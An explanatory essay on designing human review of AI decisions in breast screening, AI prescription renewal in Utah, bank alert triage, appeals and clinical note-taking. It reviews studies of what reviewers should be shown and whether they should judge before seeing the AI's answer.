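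Unlike the AI, the radiologists could also act on symptoms that women reported, such as a lump. They made 114 recalls for this reason among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that lets AI clear low-risk scans would need another way to follow up these reports.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations would have been missed, far fewer than the 204 found after warnings.

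A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach on new patients. Allegretto describes the results for 31,301 women in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under the AI strategy, examinations that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women recalled also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

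That is about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. An unread scan can't lead to a recall, so the extra recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. The increase occurred only with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

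However, ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains that every examination in the trial went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading by human readers. This is a safe way to test automatic clearance, because the human readers can still find a cancer in an examination that the AI has cleared. But it doesn't show how a programme would perform without those readers, for instance if the software began to fail on images from a new scanner.

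The Swedish researchers are cautious about this step. Gommers told ecancer that their study doesn't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

### Keeping the cut-off in the right place

These systems all depend on a cut-off score, which organisations often set according to how much work they want to save. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, includes a simulation in which the researchers chose a cut-off that would clear about half of all examinations without human reading. A cut-off chosen this way guarantees the saving, but the organisation still has to find out how many of the cases below it the AI got wrong.

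A software update can also change which cases go to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. Under the Swedish rules, more than half of these would have gone to a single reader with either version.

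The right threshold also depends on the patients and equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran alongside normal care at 12 British sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset its threshold. The AI did not influence anyone's care during this test, so the unsuitable threshold harmed no one. A hospital should run the same kind of test for a few weeks before it lets a score decide who gets a second reader.

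### Sorting by urgency

A score can also determine how soon a person looks at a case. In a US programme, an AI model called Mirai estimated breast cancer risk for women having a mammogram, and women who scored above a threshold got their results immediately. If the radiologist saw something suspicious, the woman had further imaging the same day.

HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* reports that researchers tested possible thresholds for the AI model Mirai on more than 114,000 old mammograms, looking for one that would include enough high-risk women without overwhelming the clinic. Mirai then selected 525 of about 4,100 women, or 12.7%. The wait for a diagnostic evaluation fell from several weeks to about an hour. For women who turned out to have cancer, the average time to a biopsy fell from more than two months to less than ten days.

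Mistakes are less dangerous when the AI only sorts cases by urgency. A woman with cancer and a low score loses the chance of a faster diagnosis, but a radiologist should still read her mammogram. This makes sorting a good first use of an AI score whose accuracy is still uncertain, as long as the cases at the back of the queue don't wait longer than before.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system run by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions under a temporary exemption from state rules. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The AI checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

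Human review becomes lighter as the pilot goes on. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
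| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Cases that the AI passes to a doctor get human review in every phase, and patients and pharmacists can ask for it too.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) says doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while the agreement says the first 250 patients overall. Because the pilot covers 191 drugs, reviewing 250 patients would mean an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and some drugs might not come up at all before review is relaxed.

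Even 250 renewals without an error wouldn't rule out rare, dangerous mistakes. If the AI made one such mistake in every 2,000 renewals, doctors would have only a 12% chance of seeing any in the first 250 and a 46% chance in the first 1,250. The early phases can show that errors aren't frequent, but the safety of later patients depends much more on the AI recognising difficult cases and on pharmacists noticing problems.

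The first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot produced fairly encouraging results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewing prescriptions in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them didn't need a doctor.

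A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors supported the renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This method favors the AI because the second doctor reviewed only disagreements, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To account equally for renewals that the first doctor wrongly approved, a second doctor would also have to check some of the approved renewals.

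There are other reasons for caution. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask.

Utah set a clearer standard for a second pilot, run by Legion. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it can move to the second phase. In the Legion pilot, according to a separate department page, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would meet that standard. The comparison is imperfect, because the two systems handle different drugs and a request for more information isn't always a sign of error. Still,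 setting a pass mark in advance makes it much harder to explain away a disappointing result.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The AI asks whether a drug is working but can't switch the patient to a better one, so this harm could occur even if every renewal followed the rules.

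The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason in the first phase, but it doesn't cover the later ones. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

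The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of evidence is unsurprising, because a system can't save doctors much time if they have to approve its every decision.

### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

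Banks use software to monitor accounts and payments. It raises an alert when something looks unusual, such as a large transfer from a new device or a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit.

Fraud alerts are often urgent. The bank may hold a payment until the customer confirms it, and usually learns fairly soon whether the alert was right. Banks handle money-laundering alerts more slowly. An analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. The bank may never learn whether the customer was laundering money.

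More than 90% of money-laundering alerts turn out to be false, according to common industry estimates. This can happen even with good software, because real cases are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 customers is laundering money, and the software flags 90% of them along with 3% of everyone else. For every 100,000 customers, it would raise 90 correct alerts and about 3,000 false ones, so about 97% of the alerts would be false.

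An AI system can help by ranking the alerts so that analysts see the most suspicious ones first, or by closing the least suspicious ones itself. If analysts never reach the bottom of the list, ranking an alert last has the same effect as closing it.

The evidence for closing money-laundering alerts automatically is much weaker than the evidence for clearing low-risk mammograms automatically, although the two look similar. A missed cancer usually shows up within a few years, but missed money laundering can go unnoticed because the launderer has no reason to report it. Banks also tend to train these systems on analysts' past decisions, so the AI learns which alerts analysts used to close, including any they closed by mistake.

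Much of the published work on these systems comes from banks and the companies that sell the software. It often emphasizes how many alerts the systems removed, which doesn't show whether they removed the right ones. The fraud-alert experiments by Alves and colleagues measured errors properly, but they used simulated analysts.

A bank could get better evidence by copying the Spanish trial. Analysts would review every alert as usual, without seeing the AI's output, while the bank recorded which alerts the AI would have closed. If investigators later reported some of the customers behind those alerts to the authorities, the bank would know roughly what automatic closure would have missed. It still wouldn't learn about criminals that both the analysts and the AI missed.

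### Review only on appeal

All of these systems use a score to choose which cases people review. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose letting the people affected choose instead, in *How AI can learn from the law*. The AI would make the first decision, and a person would review it only if somebody appealed, much as a higher court hears only some of the cases that lower courts decide.

They argue that this uses human expertise more efficiently. Reviewers would see relatively few cases, so they could apply clinical, moral or legal reasoning to each and consider facts about the person that are hard to turn into data. Their examples include organ allocation, fertility care and hospital readmission.

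Organ allocation also shows a weakness of the proposal. By the time a patient appeals, the organ may have gone to someone else. Review on appeal works best for decisions that an organisation can reverse, such as a refused loan or a denied insurance claim.

An appeals system also relies on people appealing, and most don't. KFF's analysis of Medicare Advantage found that insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People made many of these denials, so the figures don't measure how well AI performs, but they do show that an appeals system can leave most denials unchallenged.

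The four-in-five success rate of appeals may overstate the share of denials that were wrong, because doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win and often send documents that the insurer hadn't seen. But appeals reversed only about 300,000 denials, while 2.8 million went unchallenged. If even a quarter of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed on appeal, the appeals system missed more than twice as many wrong denials as it corrected.

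How well appeals work depends on whether the people with good cases are the ones who appeal. The lender in the previous section refused 1,000 applications a day, of which 28.5 were wrong, and its reviewers caught 60% of the errors they saw. The table compares two patterns of appeal with the lender's own choice of cases:

| Cases reviewed | Reviews a day | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from 10% of all refused applicants | 100 | 1.7 |
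| Appeals from 50% of those wrongly refused and 5% of the rest | 63 | 8.6 |
| The 180 cases with the largest expected gain | 180 | 12.1 |

In the second row, each review corrects twice as many errors as in the third, because applicants know things about their own finances that the AI lacks. In the first row, applicants can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake, and appeals achieve very little. Clearly explaining each refusal could therefore greatly increase the number of errors the lender corrects.

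People who are ill, short of time or not fluent in the language are likely to appeal less often, even when they have a good case. A lender or insurer that relies on appeals should compare appeal rates across groups. It could also review the riskiest refusals itself and leave the rest to appeals.

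## What should the reviewer be shown?

A reviewer needs the original evidence, the AI's answer, a realistic idea of how often such answers are wrong, and an easy way to change the answer. Review software often adds an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. In most experiments, these explanations haven't helped people and AI together outperform whichever does better alone. The main exceptions are explanations that people can check against the evidence.

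### The original evidence

Reviewers can't correct errors that aren't visible on the screen. A loan officer, for example, needs the bank statements as well as the income figure the AI took from them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends attaching an "evidence packet" to each value an AI reads from a document. For an income figure, the packet would contain the number, the exact text on the page, its location, and any conversion the AI made, such as from weekly to monthly pay. It would also show the AI's confidence and the result of any consistency check, such as whether the items on a payslip add up to its total.

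The screen should also include relevant evidence that the AI didn't use, which the professionals in the lending experiment didn't have. For a loan officer, this could be the applicant's letter and phone number. The officer probably doesn't need the applicant's gender or nationality, and hiding them makes the officer's own preferences less likely to affect the decision.

Anything else on the screen can draw the reviewer's attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they decided whether to accept an AI's advice about a nursing rota. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the rota. They accepted about as much advice as they did without an explanation, which suggests that it reassured them instead of helping them check. A sensible precaution is to give the evidence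 the most space and keep the explanation hidden until the reviewer opens it.

### The AI's answer and its confidence

The AI's answer should be specific enough that a reviewer could find it wrong. "Refuse this £6,000 loan" is better than "high risk", which could fit almost any outcome. The next section covers whether the answer should appear before the reviewer has formed a view.

A well-calibrated confidence score can help reviewers decide how much to rely on the AI's answer, but they may invent their own rules for using it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), 90 participants mentioned using the AI's confidence, and 27% of them had a cut-off below which they tended to distrust it. One accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%, which in a real review process would effectively automate those cases without anyone else being told.

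*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out when to show reviewers the AI's confidence, when to hide it and when to let the AI decide. The researchers asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true, and participants could search the web.

If the AI gives a probability of x, following it produces a correct answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this with the share of statements that people judged correctly when they saw that probability. At 50%, the AI was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave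 a probability of 50%.

Whether to show the AI's scores depends on the shape of V. Without scores, people know only that about 65% of statements are true, and the researchers predicted they would be right 67% of the time. Scores help them do better on statements where the AI is confident. If this gain outweighs any loss on uncertain statements, showing scores raises average accuracy. Scores could lower accuracy if people stopped making an effort, but here that effect was too small to matter.

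A second experiment tested five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no score | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three scores (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without a score | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with a score | 74.9% |

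The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. If a person must decide every case, these results support showing the AI's confidence score, and showing it as one of three levels works as well as giving an exact percentage. If the AI can decide the cases where its confidence is high, showing scores for the rest makes little difference, because a score near 50% contains little information.

The participants were members of the public checking facts, so a hospital or bank shouldn't copy the cut-offs of 33% and 69%. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that with a better AI, the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would send people far fewer statements and be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

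Professionals can misuse the AI's information too. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions. The paper concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

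### Heatmaps

AI systems that read medical images can display a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the answer. In theory, a doctor who sees that the heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image will distrust the AI's answer.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians chest X-rays and written cases like those in their later deferral experiment, and asked what was causing each patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI's predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

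| AI model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps' small benefit with the biased model could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, and even the largest gain wouldn't have made up for the harm from the bad predictions. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this clue to the model's bias didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy.

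Heatmaps add little even when the AI's predictions help reviewers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but that further increase wasn't statistically significant.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps with a plain answer for 94 radiographers and students looking for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with a confidence percentage.

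| Examinations | No AI | After the heatmap | After the yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% correct | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The plain answer seems to have influenced people more than the heatmap, in both helpful and harmful ways. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap, from about 66% to 58%. But the answer and the heatmap can't be compared cleanly, because participants always saw the answer last, after they had seen the images again. Many also used their phones, which are a poor substitute for a hospital monitor.

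The AI's percentages could be badly misleading. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence. Showing a reviewer that number is probably worse than showing no number.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two studies tested explanations on real online purchases with the same three professional fraud analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) came first, and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) corrected several of its weaknesses. Each explanation listed the six facts that most affected the fraud score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The ranges in the table cover three ways of calculating these explanations.

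| What analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: time | 2022: correct | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Transaction, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43–50 s | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 s | 9.7–11.6% |
| Transaction, score and random explanation | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |

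In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy, though that improvement could be due to chance. The researchers had also selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the purchases these analysts normally review.

The second study used the normal fraud rate and let analysts pass a case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. It also measured the money lost to errors, because an analyst could have been 85% accurate, better than any result in the table, by approving everything. The researchers assumed that a missed fraud cost three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked purchase 0.8 times the price. "Revenue lost" is the cost of these errors as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

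With the score, analysts took 28 seconds less per decision, partly because they passed on 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly improving their decisions. Lists of random facts worked about as well as real explanations, even though the analysts noticed that the random lists were worse and felt surer of their decisions with the real ones.

The study had only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the speed they gained with the score. It can't easily explain why they slowed down when they later saw explanations. In interviews, the analysts asked for context, such as whether the highlighted facts were accurate and how they related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to show the relevant part of the transaction more prominently.

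### Explanations that reviewers can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or search the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

This kind of checking can make the pair better than either alone. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. If the person always recognises a correct answer and otherwise solves the problem alone, their accuracy together is

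a + (1 − a)h

If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person can solve 60% of the cases it gets wrong, together they get 88% right.

A list of the facts that influenced an AI's decision doesn't let a reviewer tell whether the decision is correct. A fraud analyst can confirm that a card is new and the delivery address is unusual, and still not know whether the purchase is fraudulent.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they were shown the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

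This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification, made when the results were already known. The five successes also involved mazes and question-answering, which are much easier to check than a diagnosis. The *JAMA* experiment shows that a visible flaw isn't enough if people don't notice it or don't act on it.

Explanations may also serve goals other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people made fairer parole decisions when they saw information about the AI's fairness, even though nobody can verify in advance whether a prisoner will reoffend. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with this information (57%) as without it (59%).

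Reviewers can often check a claim that something is present more easily than a claim that it is absent. A path that hits a wall, for example, doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. A mark on a mammogram lets a radiologist examine one suspicious spot, but the lack of marks elsewhere doesn't help the radiologist verify that the rest of the image is clear.

A loan officer can verify an applicant's income, debts and the arithmetic, but not that the applicant will repay. The most useful explanation of a refusal is therefore often the affordability calculation, with each number linked to its source.

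### Notes written by language models

Some clinics use AI to listen to consultations and write the clinical notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial at an Australian hospital service, where 100 clinicians used such a system in 7,499 consultations. In a sample of 21 notes, clinicians kept about 58% of the AI's text. Of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey, 88% thought the notes were good, but 47% had noticed false or invented content, including medicines, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed.

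One doctor couldn't remember whether something in a note had really happened. The doctor said that double-checking "could take just as long as if you were writing it yourself".

Links can make this checking faster. The software splits the note into statements and links each one to the passage in the transcript, test result or letter that supports it. Clicking "allergic to penicillin" opens the transcript at the point where the allergy came up. If the software finds no supporting passage, it flags the statement, and the clinician removes it or confirms it with the patient.

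The clinician still has to read the linked passage, because "allergic to penicillin" might link to a remark about the patient's sister. Links also can't show what a note leaves out. In the Australian trial, clinicians had to add medical history and scan details that nobody had said aloud.

Google's g-AMIE interviews patients by text and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, but it isn't supposed to give patients individual medical advice. A doctor reviews the case later and decides what to tell them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues designed the review screen with the help of ten doctors (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). The screen shows the full interview on the left, the AI's note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

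In a test of 60 cases with actors playing patients, the reviewing doctors sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits had improved 4, worsened 13 and made no difference to the quality of 43. When the same group of reviewers checked the work of less experienced doctors, whose diagnoses were generally weaker, their edits improved 12 out of 60.

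So a well-designed screen with all the evidence on it didn't ensure good corrections. The review still provided some protection, because the doctors could stop a message they didn't trust. It also took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study. But the cases were simulated, and the doctors were new to this way of working.

The test also showed why a transcript isn't always enough. The AI asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, though this was more than either group of human interviewers. The reviewing doctor would have had to notice which questions were missing. A short list of the standard questions the AI didn't ask would make these gaps much easier to see.

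### Failure conditions and the reason for review

The screen should warn reviewers when a case belongs to a group on which the AI does badly. The AI in the radiography study performed well on its developers' test images but poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. A radiographer who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the AI's percentages.

General warnings may not achieve much. The warning in the lending experiment didn't stop professionals from following the discriminatory AI. A warning is more likely to help if it appears only on affected cases and names something to check, such as "income changed recently, so check the latest payslip". The organisation should test whether such warnings raise the catch rate, because reviewers may learn to ignore them too.

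Reviewers also benefit from knowing why they received a case. At the retailer in the fraud studies, the software approved purchases with scores below 500 out of 1,000 and rejected those above 617. Analysts reviewed the ones in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules had selected. If a rule selected the purchase, the analyst can start with what triggered the rule, but if it was sent because the score was inconclusive, the analyst has to look more widely.

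Reviewers may take a blank space where the AI has withheld its answer as a sign that nothing is wrong, as some clinicians perhaps did in Jabbour's deferral experiment. It might help to put a note next to each deferred condition saying that the AI has given no answer for it. The only reason for review that the screen must hide is that a case is a seeded test, because reviewers would take special care with it if they knew.

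### The FDA's test for independent review

Under US law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one criterion is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient.

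The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued on 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that developers provide the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds to this list relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown. A program that recommends a drug dose might therefore show the patient's weight and kidney function, the guideline it applied, and a note that a recent blood test is missing.

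In the revision, the FDA also now considers time-critical decisions under the independent-review criterion, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). This makes sense, because a full explanation is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how far the software automates the decision. But Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical, so developers of emergency software can't be sure how the criterion applies to their products.

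The FDA regulates a product that fails the test as a device, but doesn't ban it for failing. Software that analyses medical images is a device whatever its screen shows. Passing doesn't prove that clinicians catch errors, because the test covers what the software lets them review, not how well they review it. A hospital can use the FDA's list as a minimum for what its screens show, and then measure how often its own clinicians catch errors.

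### The means to override

The sepsis study showed that reviewers need more options than "accept" and "reject". The fraud analysts also needed a way to hand over cases they couldn't settle. Most screens should let reviewers accept the output, change it, ask for more information or send the case to a senior colleague.

Accepting and overriding the AI's decision should take similar effort. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written justification, a busy reviewer has a reason to accept. A short list of reasons for every decision, with space for a comment, is fairer and produces better records.

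*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording the reviewer's action, the time, the reason and any later correction. The organisation can then count the AI errors that reviewers corrected, the errors they accepted, the correct outputs they changed and the unclear cases they passed on. The first three counts, with the number of correct outputs left unchanged, give the catch rate and the false override rate.

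### A completed screen for a refused loan

Here is how the screen might look for one application, with invented figures. Every amount in the calculation opens the document it came from.

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Application | £6,000 over three years, repayments of £199 a month |
| Reason for review | The AI recommends refusal, and the expected error rate is above the lender's 1.65% threshold |
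| AI's answer | Refuse: the applicant would be £129 short each month, and the lender requires at least £100 left over |
| Calculation | Average income £1,310 − regular costs £1,240 − repayment £199 = −£129 |
| Confidence | In random audits, loan officers disagreed with 4 in 100 refusals with this score |
| Warning | Income changed recently. Officers disagreed with 18 in 100 refusals of such applicants. Check the latest payslip |
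| Original evidence | Bank statements: pay of £920 in April, £920 in May and £2,090 in June. Employer's letter: the applicant returned full-time from parental leave on 1 June |
| Missing information | Childcare costs since the return to work |
| Actions | Refuse; approve; offer a smaller loan; ask the applicant; send to a senior officer |
| Reason for decision | AI's figures correct; figure wrong or out of date; new evidence; information missing; other |

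The AI's arithmetic is correct, but its average includes two months of reduced pay. On the current salary of £2,090, the applicant would have £651 left after regular costs and the repayment. The loan therefore meets the lender's requirement unless childcare costs more than £551 a month. The officer chooses "ask the applicant" and "information missing", and the lender puts the refusal on hold until the applicant replies.

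## Should the reviewer judge before seeing the AI's answer?

Reviewers who record their own judgement first are usually less swayed by the AI, but their final decisions aren't reliably more accurate. Judging first tends to improve accuracy when the AI is often wrong and reduce it when the AI is usually right. It may be more useful for assessing reviewers or getting an independent opinion for someone else to weigh.

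Judging first is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little from it. A doctor who has read "abnormal" may listen to a heart for a murmur rather than with an open mind. *Do as AI say* suggests that advice can prompt this search for confirming features, and reports that physicians with less expertise in the task were particularly likely to agree with advice.

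A reviewer who judges first examines the evidence, records an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Radiologists call this using the AI as a "second reader". With a "concurrent reader", the AI's marks are visible during the first reading. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes as a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual reasoning. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

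### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether judging first helps when an AI starts to fail. Of the 48 participants, all described as physicians in the paper, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

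The researchers edited the recommendations so that the AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Accuracy across the two groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. The researchers had expected judging first to help. But in the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

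The accuracy of participants' unaided first judgements stayed about the same throughout, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

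The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Participants had no patient to examine, and a real malfunction might be subtler or intermittent. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 people, and the 13-point gap in the last block could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judging first is an unreliable safeguard than that it does harm.

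### Less influence, whether the AI is right or wrong

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. This difference looks small partly because most findings were absent. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

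On the findings where experts are most likely to agree, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. On these figures, a 4-point gain on the AI's errors and a 2-point loss on its correct answers, judging first would reduce errors overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in the study was wrong on 6% of all findings.

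The result that seems most favourable to forcing comes from Buçinca and colleagues. They asked 199 members of the public to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, and it identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

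When the AI was wrong, participants in these three forcing conditions chose the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for those without AI. Across all the questions, participants scored 57% in the forcing conditions and 56% with immediate suggestions, so lower accuracy when the AI was right offset most of the forcing conditions' gain when it was wrong. The three forcing conditions didn't differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than a delay.

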